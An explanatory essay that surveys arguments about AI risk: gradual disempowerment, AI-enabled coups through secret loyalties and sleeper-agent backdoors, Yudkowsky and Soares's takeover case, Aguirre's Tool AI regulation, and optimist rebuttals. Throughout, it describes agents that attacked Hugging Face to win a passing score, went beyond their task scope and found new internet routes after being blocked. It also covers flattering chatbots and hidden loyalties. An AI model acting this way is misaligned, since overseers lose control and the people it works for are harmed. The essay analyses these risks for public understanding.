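Assistants would help most by working out agreements between competitors and checking that everyone kept them. Companies may have little reason to sell assistants that also give users unwelcome warnings. If users prefer the kind of conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, developers who train assistants on users' immediate approval will tend to produce assistants that flatter them.

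Other critics think Kulveit and colleagues are too optimistic about the starting point. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. (Others reply that the rich and the majority usually want the same policies.) If the public is already this weak, it has fewer defences than the scenario assumes and may be slower to notice that anything is wrong. This doesn't refute the argument, which only requires that institutions serve people better now than they would if they no longer needed them. It is a bigger problem for plans that rely on voters to correct course later.

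### Taking power with obedient AI

If people lost influence suddenly, there would be no time for any of these remedies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could seize a state using AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

Officials' power to refuse orders matters in democracies too. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency ten months later. If obedient software had held all three posts, there would have been no resignations to cause an outcry.

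The simplest route to a coup is to replace such people with AI systems that openly obey the leader. This could begin without a plot. In one scenario Davidson and colleagues describe, a government under threat of war rushes to buy robot soldiers. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but doesn't specify which comes first when the two conflict.

Loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could tell its AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until it reached systems that the army bought without knowing about it. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until a trigger appears. Davidson and colleagues think that inserting a sophisticated secret loyalty into a leading model without anyone noticing would have been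 very difficult in 2025. Doing so becomes easier as AI takes over AI research, because fewer people are there to notice.

A third danger is that a few people have exclusive use of the most capable systems. If AI matches the efficiency of the human brain by 2030, a leading company could run millions or billions of copies. Whoever commanded them could out-plan any opponent or hide loyalties that outside auditors could not find. They might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

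All of this depends on AI far more capable than what existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and they don't claim to know how many leaders would attempt a coup. They believe countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. They recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups and that companies audit them for hidden loyalties, with security measures that apply even to senior executives. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent anyone from controlling enough of it to take over.

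A leader might remove some of these protections or use them to gain control. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* imagines leaders citing the danger of a coup to justify appointing their allies to supervise AI companies. To prevent this, the supervisors would have to answer to someone other than the leader. Davidson and colleagues want legislatures to build their own technical expertise.

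### Why better control can help the wrong people

*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls one side effect of alignment the "bad principal problem". If the person an AI obeys wants to misuse it, making it more obedient makes the misuse more effective. For example, someone plotting a coup would struggle to carry it out with robots that ignored one order in ten. Research that makes such robots obey reliably helps the plotter along with everyone else who uses them.

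Engineers could instead build AI that refuses illegal orders, but then they must decide which orders count as illegal. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president may disagree about what the law is. Operators can also easily deceive an AI that knows only what they tell it. Some people would go further and give a trustworthy AI the final say, partly to keep human tyrants from taking power.

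Whether alignment research reduces the total danger depends on how likely an AI takeover and a human power grab are to begin with. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without further research there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover and a 2% chance that a small group seizes power with AI. If research cuts the first to 2% but raises the second to 5%, the total falls from 12% to 7%. But for someone who puts the chance of a takeover at only 1%, the same research can remove at most one percentage point of risk while adding three. So two people can agree that alignment research makes a human power grab more likely and still disagree about whether to fund it.

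### Casper's case against alignment research

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is joining Harvard as a professor of public policy, told Shapira in 2026 that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He also supports pausing AI development and puts the chance of doom at 5% to 10%. But Shapira describes him as relatively unworried about rogue superintelligence and more concerned that a handful of companies will enfeeble the public.

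Casper argues that alignment would be enough for safety only if the way whole systems interact caused no catastrophe and the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI with nuclear technology, which is almost perfectly "aligned" because it produces electricity or destroys cities when its users want it to. Nuclear weapons still endanger the world because of its institutions. He also suspects that AI companies emphasise alignment because it lets them present the machines, rather than themselves, as the threat.

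Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not it goes rogue, and warns that much alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities. RLHF lends some support to that warning, since it made chatbots both better behaved and far easier to sell.

A critic replied under Casper's essay that nobody should regret the invention of strict containment just because some laboratories study dangerous viruses without it. Casper agreed that such protocols are good to have. Their main disagreement was over whether the field needed to get better at alignment at all. In 2025, Casper thought it more likely than not that the field was already good enough.

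The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against that, since OpenAI had the motive and the money to build well-behaved agents. Casper could fairly respond that OpenAI's own institutional mistakes let the attack go as far as it did. But better management would not by itself have made the agents less prone to break rules.

### Naam's case for many competing AIs

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist born in Egypt under a dictatorship, also thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk. But while Casper wants governments to restrain the companies, Naam worries that the restraints could themselves lead to totalitarianism, and he wants to spread AI more widely. *Plural AI* (Naam, 2026) calls for many competing systems, including open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Naam considers AI more like the printing press than nuclear weapons, and points out that Pope Alexander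 VI declared in 1501 that the Church had to keep full control over the presses. He argues that competition erodes monopolies, that people with access to good AI can defend their own computers, and that developers can use one another's models to check their own.

Wide access also gives more people the means to do harm. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* argues that as hacking ability like that of Anthropic's Mythos model reaches other companies and eventually open models, a smaller group will be able to disrupt critical infrastructure when it chooses, making some kinds of coup easier. Naam expects break-ins to get worse in the near term, before defenders catch up. He adds that many attackers already use closed commercial models by tricking their safeguards, so keeping models closed doesn't guarantee that they won't be misused.

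The safest number of organisations with access to powerful AI depends largely on whether anyone can respond after the first serious misuse. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of attempting something catastrophic. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 0.5% with five organisations and 63% with a thousand. If defenders can stop nearly every attack or repair the damage, as they might with hacking, a thousand may still be safer than five, because no one organisation can dominate the others. But if one successful attack could kill millions, as an engineered virus might, a thousand is far too many. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

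Competition is also a poor defence against the gradual loss of influence, because it pushes firms and states to replace people. One commenter under *The Alignment Trap* argues that power can be spread widely among AIs and still end up outside human hands. A government strong enough to restrain every company might slow this process, but it would also be a much more attractive target for a coup.

Davidson and colleagues take a position between Casper's and Naam's. They want several independent organisations to have access to the most capable systems, so that each can check the others, without giving the same access to everyone. This would work only if the organisations were independent in practice. A court, a legislature and an auditor that all used the same company's model to watch the government could all fail in the same way, particularly if that model had a secret loyalty.

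## Why do some hold that superintelligence should not be built?

Some people think nobody should build superintelligence, at least for now. Their reasons differ, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest. Yampolskiy thinks people could never control such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. The Statement on Superintelligence, a petition from October 2025, demands scientific agreement and public support before anyone builds it, and someone who thinks the technical problem is fairly easy could still sign it.

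### Is control impossible in principle?

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy claims that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. He thinks a controlled superintelligence is impossible to build, because "by definition such entity can't exist". Part of his argument is that nobody can show that a system with an element of chance in its behaviour will always be completely safe, while a deterministic system, which always responds to the same input in the same way, would cope too badly with new situations to be superintelligent.

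The first half sets a very high standard. Nobody can show that an aircraft is always 100% safe, and people fly anyway. An AI with a one-in-a-billion chance per year of escaping control would fail Yampolskiy's test, but almost anyone else would accept that risk. The second half looks doubtful, because even with their randomness turned off, today's language models can answer questions nobody has asked before. And if, by definition, a system is superintelligent only when nobody can control it, companies might still build a slightly less capable one that does most of what people hoped for.

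*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses mathematics to reach a similar conclusion. It considers a checker that could examine any program and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people. Someone could take an ordinary program, such as one that searches for a number with some unusual property, and add an instruction to do something harmful once the search ends. To judge the combined program, the checker would have to determine whether the search ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

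The proof is about all possible programs, including ones nobody would want to build. It applies to pacemaker software too, yet engineers can prove useful facts about particular programs. A cautious developer could refuse to run any AI whose safety it couldn't prove, but today's methods are far from able to prove that an advanced AI is safe. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, hopes researchers will extend such proofs to AI, but he notes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that they currently work for quite short programs and simple properties.

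### Yudkowsky and Soares, step by step

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes a narrower claim, about present methods and understanding. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and later concluded that this was dangerous. MIRI now says its research leaders would put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

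The argument starts with how companies make AI. As Kraus explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, and a fairly simple procedure adjusts them for months until the model performs well. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". They compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour. A programmer can find a fault in ordinary software by reading it line by line, but nobody can do that with 500 billion numbers.

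Collier, in *More Was Possible*, suggests that growing AI might make it safer. Developers grow models from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. So far, the motives behind chatbots' bad behaviour have also been easy to understand. For example, chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps users coming back. Collier also points out that Yudkowsky expected the same disaster in 2006, when he thought programmers would write AI by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would shift suddenly as it rapidly improved itself. If this is still the real reason, the opacity of today's models matters less to the case than the book implies.

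The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted a passing score, which is a very ordinary motive, and they explained it in readable English. This supports Collier, but it also suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares can make their argument without the word "alien". A familiar motive can be dangerous enough in a system that keeps pursuing it when it knows people would object.

They then argue that training doesn't determine what a system comes to want. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and people ended up craving ice cream. Similarly, a developer might reward honesty and helpfulness and get a system with strange goals that happened to produce honest, helpful behaviour during training. Those goals could lead to very different behaviour in an unfamiliar environment.

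Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, inspect the results and add tests. Another reply is that people crave ice cream because they ate it and their brains rewarded them, so developers can avoid bad habits by not rewarding bad behaviour. But developers can withhold a reward only if they notice the behaviour. OpenAI's training unintentionally reinforced agents' attempts to probe the limits of their environment.

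The word "want" has drawn criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Stockfish, a chess program, "wants" to win in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and usually wins. They say that whether this is really wanting is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet objects that much of their argument makes sense only if machines really will want things, because real wants would affect what the machines do.

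To predict a system's behaviour, though, it seems enough to know that it steers towards a result and finds another route when people block the first. Stockfish beats people at chess whether or not it wants anything. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes an experiment in which models gave positive judgments about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time when told that positive judgments would bring "punishment". This made the reviewer take machine goals more seriously, as a step towards a goal though not yet a goal. The experiment is weak evidence even for that, since a threat to punish one answer is also a fairly clear request for the other. The July agents, which found new ways onto the internet after engineers closed the old ones, are better evidence.

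### Does humanity get only one try?

The argument depends most on the claim that the first attempt at superhuman AI has to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to building a space probe, whose defects may show up only after launch, when nobody can reach it. They also compare it to designing a reactor, where a reaction can escalate faster than the operators can respond, and to defending a computer against an attacker who looks for every unusual case. In alignment, the attacker may be the AI itself. They write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test", because we can learn little about a system that can kill everyone by studying one that can't.

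Collier thinks this requires AI to leap quickly from below human level to far above it, an assumption the book barely defends. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, researchers can learn from each generation and will have more than one chance. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on such a leap. Kraus similarly sees no reason to expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to take over.

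Yudkowsky is right that there can be a first dangerous system without a sudden leap in ability. If ability grows by 1% a month, there will still be a first month in which a takeover would work, and a system that had been waiting for its chance would behave differently from then on. But Collier is right that the size of the step matters. A method that worked on last month's model is much more likely to work on one that is 1% more capable than on one that is ten times as capable. Recent progress has included no overnight leap. Anthropic's faster pace leaves people less time to learn from each model, but it doesn't make the lessons useless.

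Even a misaligned superintelligence would still have to win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army, and they spend three chapters on a story in which an AI called Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that make it up), starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. Better security at AI companies and biological laboratories would obstruct Sable, and so would cheap models that monitored it constantly. Carlsmith makes a related observation about people, that one uneducated human alone would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power comes largely from groups and accumulated technology. (He adds that AI systems could form groups and use technology too.)

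Kraus also found it unrealistic that investigators in the story blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks. Seven months after his review, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI realised at first that OpenAI's agents were behind the July attack. That makes the story somewhat less far-fetched, although the real confusion lasted only days, while Sable's plague goes unexplained for years.

Each step of the argument is plausible, but together they don't make the conclusion nearly certain. Suppose the argument has four stages: training leaves unintended goals, safety work fails to catch them in time, the system takes over, and people die. Someone who gave each stage an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, would put the chance of all four at 41%. To get above 90%, they would have to be more than 97% sure of each stage on average. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that disaster can happen in many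 ways, so blocking one doesn't help much. Even a 4% chance of disaster would still be a strong reason for caution.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* avoids these disputes by being very short. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The institute had counted 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

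The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They presumably disagree about most things, but they could all sign because the Statement gives no probability of disaster. Its case rests partly on consent: even someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that superintelligence goes badly might object to a few companies taking that chance on everyone's behalf. The institute's polling found 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. About three in ten chose neither, and the results need independent confirmation because the poll came from campaigners.

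The Statement doesn't say who would decide that scientists agree, or how anyone would measure buy-in. The AI Impacts survey showed that researchers don't agree now, by any reasonable standard. They may also struggle to reach agreement under a strict ban, because evidence that people can build superintelligence safely might have to come from systems close to it, and the ban would stop researchers from building those too.

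### Building tools instead

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* offers the most detailed alternative. He thinks AI is dangerous when it combines three properties: autonomy (carrying out many-step tasks without much human oversight), generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (expert-level skill). He wants developers to build "Tool AI", systems that lack at least one of the three. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but not general, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly skilled but neither general nor autonomous. On the essay's website, Russell sums up the argument: building AGI is suicidal, people do it for its enormous benefits, and they can get those benefits without it.

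Aguirre proposes regulating systems according to how many of the properties they have. Developers would have to make a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
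| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The computing limits are 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. A cluster of chips working at the second limit would reach the first in about 116 days. When Aguirre wrote, in March 2025, no company had trained a system with 10²⁷ operations. Companies would have to start reporting their use at 10²⁵ operations or at 10¹⁸ per second, a rate that took about 1,000 of the AI chips then common. He would enforce these rules partly through the chips, which only a handful of companies make. The chips could count their own operations and stop working unless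 someone renewed their licence.

Yudkowsky and Soares would go much further. Collier reports that they want to ban owning more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Aguirre's reporting rule begins at more than a hundred times that number. She attributes the difference to Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that an AI could improve its own code so much that the amount of hardware would hardly matter.

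Aguirre's liability rules could take effect sooner than new regulation. Normally a victim has to show that a company was at fault, which is difficult when nobody understands how the product works. For systems strong in all three properties, Aguirre wants strict liability, which would make developers and hosts liable for harm however careful they had been. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the responsible companies would be liable and would have to settle among themselves who pays. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A company could avoid the stricter rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used less than a tenth of the computing limits.

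Liability would give companies a reason to prefer AI tools. But a company worth one trillion dollars can't pay for ten trillion dollars of damage, and after an AI takeover there would be no court to sue in. Aguirre accepts that liability is unsuited to large-scale risks and that regulation has to replace it.

### Would the tools stay tools?

A common reply is that people would turn the tools into agents. Gwern Branwen made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent that acts for itself is faster and cheaper than a tool that waits for a person to approve each step, and it can become more capable by choosing what to try and learn next. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, adds that companies and governments trying to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective agents they can get.

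The industry has behaved much as they predicted. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the AI he expects as able to work autonomously for days or weeks, as a smart employee would. Aguirre admits that greatly increasing one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be turned into an agent. His definition therefore counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, which puts many products sold as tools in tier 3. The July agents worked for days without supervision on expert-level hacking, so the leading models of 2026 probably belong there already. Applying his tiers now would mean withdrawing or restricting existing products, which Aguirre says is exceedingly difficult once a system has spread.

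The computing limits would also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for the most advanced AI, then after five years a developer could do with 10²⁷ operations what would have taken nearly 10²⁹ at the start. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to cut the limit to about 10²⁵, where the reporting rule now begins. Aguirre concedes that such a limit would not be useful for very long, but defends it as a way to gain time.

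A ban would also forgo benefits, though Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, and he quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. But AlphaFold had a clearly defined problem and a large collection of known protein structures to learn from. Much of medicine has neither, and may benefit more from general systems that can run long investigations themselves. Aguirre accepts that cures would come later and calls this "a real cost", but he argues that people can still get the benefits of AGI after a delay, whereas a disaster would be permanent.

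### Would superintelligence give its builders power?

Companies and governments race because they expect the winner to become more powerful. Aguirre disputes this in a later essay, *Control Inversion*, arguing that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will increasingly absorb people's power instead of adding to it. He argues that meaningful control requires people to be able to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks they could not reliably do any of these things with a superintelligence.

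If a chief executive lived at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company, her staff would experience 400 hours, or ten working weeks, while she slept for eight hours. Even loyal, well-meaning staff couldn't wait ten weeks for a signature, so they would find ways to work around her until she decided very little. Humans could end up in her position, since Amodei expects AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, finds the analogy "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435*. He concedes that such arguments are getting harder to rebut, because deployed systems now show problems that Aguirre and others warned about for years.

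Aguirre adds a more formal argument in *Keep the Future Human*. Roughly stated, Ashby's law of requisite variety, from control theory, is that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways to vary. A person in charge of a superintelligence would then be like a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's rules required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern couldn't direct it.

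The analogy proves less than it appears to. A thermostat with one dial can keep a room at 20 degrees, even though the air can move in countless ways, because its owner only cares about the temperature. People might likewise need to control only a few things, as Chin and colleagues suggest. However, a superintelligence with other goals, unlike air, would look for ways around its controls. So Ashby's law is a serious problem mainly if alignment has failed. If alignment has succeeded, the speed gap remains, and people might be well looked after by a system they no longer direct.

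Most plans for closing the gap use AI helpers to supervise stronger AI. Aguirre imagines the fern charming a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up through a graduate, a manager and an executive to the head of General Motors, with 16 handovers in all. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving what the fern wanted, the chance that all 16 succeed is 44%. At 99% per handover it is 85%, and at 99.9% it is 98%. The chain could therefore work, but only if each link is very reliable or people can detect and repair a broken one.

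Aguirre's conclusion that the race is self-defeating also depends on when control fails. A system somewhat below superintelligence might obey its owner and make him very powerful for years, as people who worry about AI-enabled coups expect. A leader who cared mostly about those years could still want to win the race. *Control Inversion* also describes one way developers might in theory build controlled superintelligence. They would prove their systems' properties and expand the systems' abilities slowly, though this would mean reversing nearly all current priorities.

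### Where the dispute with the conditional view lies

Apart from Yampolskiy, nearly everyone discussed here would allow superintelligence under some conditions. MIRI wants to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment. Aguirre would let countries raise the computing limits once developers can guarantee safety, after a worldwide discussion. Supporters of the conditional view also set conditions, so the main disagreement is over whether people can do the safety work while building more and more capable systems. Aguirre calls it dangerous to develop a system first and then decide whether it is deeply unsafe, partly because of the pressure to use something so expensive. Supporters of the conditional view reply that some problems can't be studied until a system has them.

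A position between these is to delay superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that published a grim forecast of AI development in 2025, now proposes delaying it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but think they can slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

Supporters of the conditional view should move towards supporting a ban if safety methods keep failing from one generation of models to the next, or if models begin to disguise the reasoning that investigators could read in July. A sudden leap in ability would be an even stronger reason to do so, because it would undermine their hope of learning as they go.

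Yudkowsky and Soares ought to become less pessimistic if a method developed on weak models kept working, unchanged, on much stronger ones that had hidden opportunities to misbehave. They should also become less pessimistic if researchers could predict a model's behaviour in untested situations by inspecting its numbers. They might reply that we can't learn about a system that could take over by testing one that is too weak to do so. In that case only a proof, or a quite different way of building AI, would satisfy them, and Collier's complaint that they admit evidence selectively would be hard to answer. Yampolskiy's argument is even harder to test by experiment, but a single verified design that stayed controllable as its abilities grew would count against it.

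## Why do others expect AGI to turn out well without special safety work?

People who expect AGI to go well have different reasons. Some trust the record of technology and markets. Others think that intelligence improves values, that engineers and customers will weed out unsafe systems, or that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. These arguments are independent of one another, and only some conflict with the conditional view.

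### Does technology reliably make life better?

Marc Andreessen made the best-known case in two 2023 essays. *Why AI Will Save the World* describes AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, with no more goals than a toaster. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* extends the argument to technology in general. Andreessen thinks growth comes mostly from technology and markets, so slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. If that holds for AI, a rule that costs a company $1 of profit could cost everyone else $49.

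Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos". Its followers also argue from physics that living things and civilisations persist by capturing energy, that the ones that do it better spread, and that people should speed this process up. Some don't mind whether future minds are human, which brings them close to successionism. The weak step is inferring that what spreads is good, since locusts also capture energy very effectively.

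The record does favour technology on the whole. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before the age of five, and about one in twenty-five does now. But the record can't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it down. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics who say their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world are making a claim that is hard to test. Confidence that no such catastrophe will happen is just as hard to test.

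The history of technology also includes a good deal of restraint. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* recalls a cartoon about a lineman who burned to death in New York's overhead wires in 1889, and says it is fortunate that nobody enacted a moratorium on electricity. New York came fairly close to a local one. After the death, the mayor ordered dangerous wires cut down, and many streets went without electric light while companies moved their cables underground. The city restricted one way of delivering electricity and kept the rest. The article itself calls for developers to build ethical values into their models at the deepest level, which most researchers would call alignment.

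Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI is much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. The same AI that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine, and AI might help against asteroids, climate change or famine. These are good reasons to want AI, but a virus can cross the world in weeks, whereas the fastest Covid vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. Most of that time went to trials and manufacturing.

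People did safety work on most earlier technologies, so even if technology nearly always improves life, it doesn't follow that AI will do so without safety work. Andreessen's argument shows instead that delaying AI can lead to deaths, which anyone who proposes a delay has to take into account.

### Would a more intelligent machine be kinder?

The claim that intelligence brings benevolence is far more ambitious. Its moral-realist version needs four steps:

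1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system would discover them.
3. Recognising them would move the system to act on them.
4. Its acting on them would be good for people.

The first two steps have serious defenders. Any advanced civilisation would presumably discover prime numbers, and moral truths might be similar. The philosopher Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator. Someone who starts out defending her own interests has to give reasons that others can accept, and she may come to see that their interests count as much as hers. On this account, people came to reject slavery partly by thinking harder about it.

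Most critics object to the third step. Internalist philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Externalists reply with the example of the amoralist, a person who knows that theft is wrong and doesn't care. An internalist can say that the amoralist doesn't really understand what "wrong" means. But this invites Bostrom's reply that a machine could plan superbly without this kind of understanding.

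Similarly, many of the July agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task but continued anyway. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* quotes one that gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". A rule about scope is not a moral truth, and a defender could say that these agents were not yet intelligent enough. That reply is at least testable, because it implies that if developers trained a series of increasingly capable models without any alignment training, the later ones would break fewer rules. The incidents of 2026 give little reason to expect that result.

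People less often notice that the fourth step could fail even if the other three hold. If the moral truth is that happiness should be as great as possible, whoever feels it, a perfectly moral machine might replace people with digital minds that get more happiness out of the same energy. Many people also believe that humans treat farm animals very badly, and a machine that agreed might not put human interests first. Someone who wants humanity to keep its influence can't just assume that doing so is morally right.

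A weaker version appeals to evidence about people. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that smarter societies cooperate more. But the essay's main example is less comforting, because Britain's many inventors helped it build an empire and outcompete weaker states. People who cooperate within a group can still treat outsiders harshly, especially those who can't hit back.

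If all four steps were true, the conditional view would be false, at least for AI that becomes wise before it becomes powerful. Nobody would need to align such a system, and it would presumably refuse to help a tyrant. Engineers would still have to worry about earlier, less intelligent systems.

### What did Pinker and Alexander disagree about?

Most optimists make no claim about the moral wisdom of machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker is a good example. On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's forecast *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, arguing that debates reward clever put-downs, and called most doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander answered with his own letter, and Pinker replied at length in November.

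Pinker first argues that these scenarios treat intelligence as one quantity that rises from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that later models will be more intelligent again. He admits that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason for it to stop just below human level. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores. He also cites a 2017 parody paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

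Alexander also counts Pinker's past predictions against him. In 2022, a language model could fail to work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there, and Pinker doubted that larger models would get past such failures. They did, and Alexander now credits an unreleased OpenAI model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem about fluid flow. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities at the time, while Pinker was more impressed by its blunders.

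Alexander has the stronger argument about capability. But a common factor in test scores isn't evidence against Pinker's other point, that knowledge depends on experiments. A superhuman AI biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow, which limits how fast it could transform medicine. The need for experiments slows hacking less, because an agent can run thousands in an afternoon.

Pinker also thinks doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site summarising a report by The Decoder. His main target is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips. He objects that such an AI would have to pursue one goal and ignore everything else. This is a fair criticism of the paperclip story, since developers train today's models to balance many aims. However, instrumental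 convergence can arise from any goal that more resources would help achieve, even without a desire for power. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire on both men's essays, has Alexander argue that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended. The July agents ended up with such goals even though nobody had given them a desire to dominate.

According to Robbins, Pinker also sees a safeguard in AI's reliance on chips and electricity that people provide, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of that supply. The safeguard is real for now, but it works only if someone notices the problem and is willing to switch off a system that customers, companies and perhaps armies depend on. It will weaken as AI takes over more of the work of running factories and power stations.

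They also disagree about numbers. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. In 2023 he complained that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning out of dubious assumptions, a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes with some approval. He is right that nobody has measured these probabilities, but a regulator who has to approve or reject a powerful model still has to judge the risk, even without writing down a number.

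Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Pinker concedes that he underestimated language models and did not expect companies to release them so recklessly. IT Home reports that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering built on independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. The measures Pinker wants are safety work, and he seems to hold a mild form of the conditional view that leaves out extinction.

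### Have engineers and customers made other technologies safe?

Yann LeCun makes the engineering argument most clearly by comparing AI with jet engines, which nobody proved safe in advance. He also argues that the urge to dominate evolved in social species, and that a machine therefore won't have it unless someone builds it in.

Since 2022, LeCun has proposed systems that predict the results of possible actions and choose the plan that best meets their objectives, which would include guardrails. One guardrail would stop a household robot from swinging its arm near people while holding a knife. He considers language models hard to control because they lack this structure. His reassurance therefore applies mostly to machines that companies might build one day, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face were built on language models. Specifying the guardrails, and checking that the robot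 correctly predicts who is nearby, would also be safety work.

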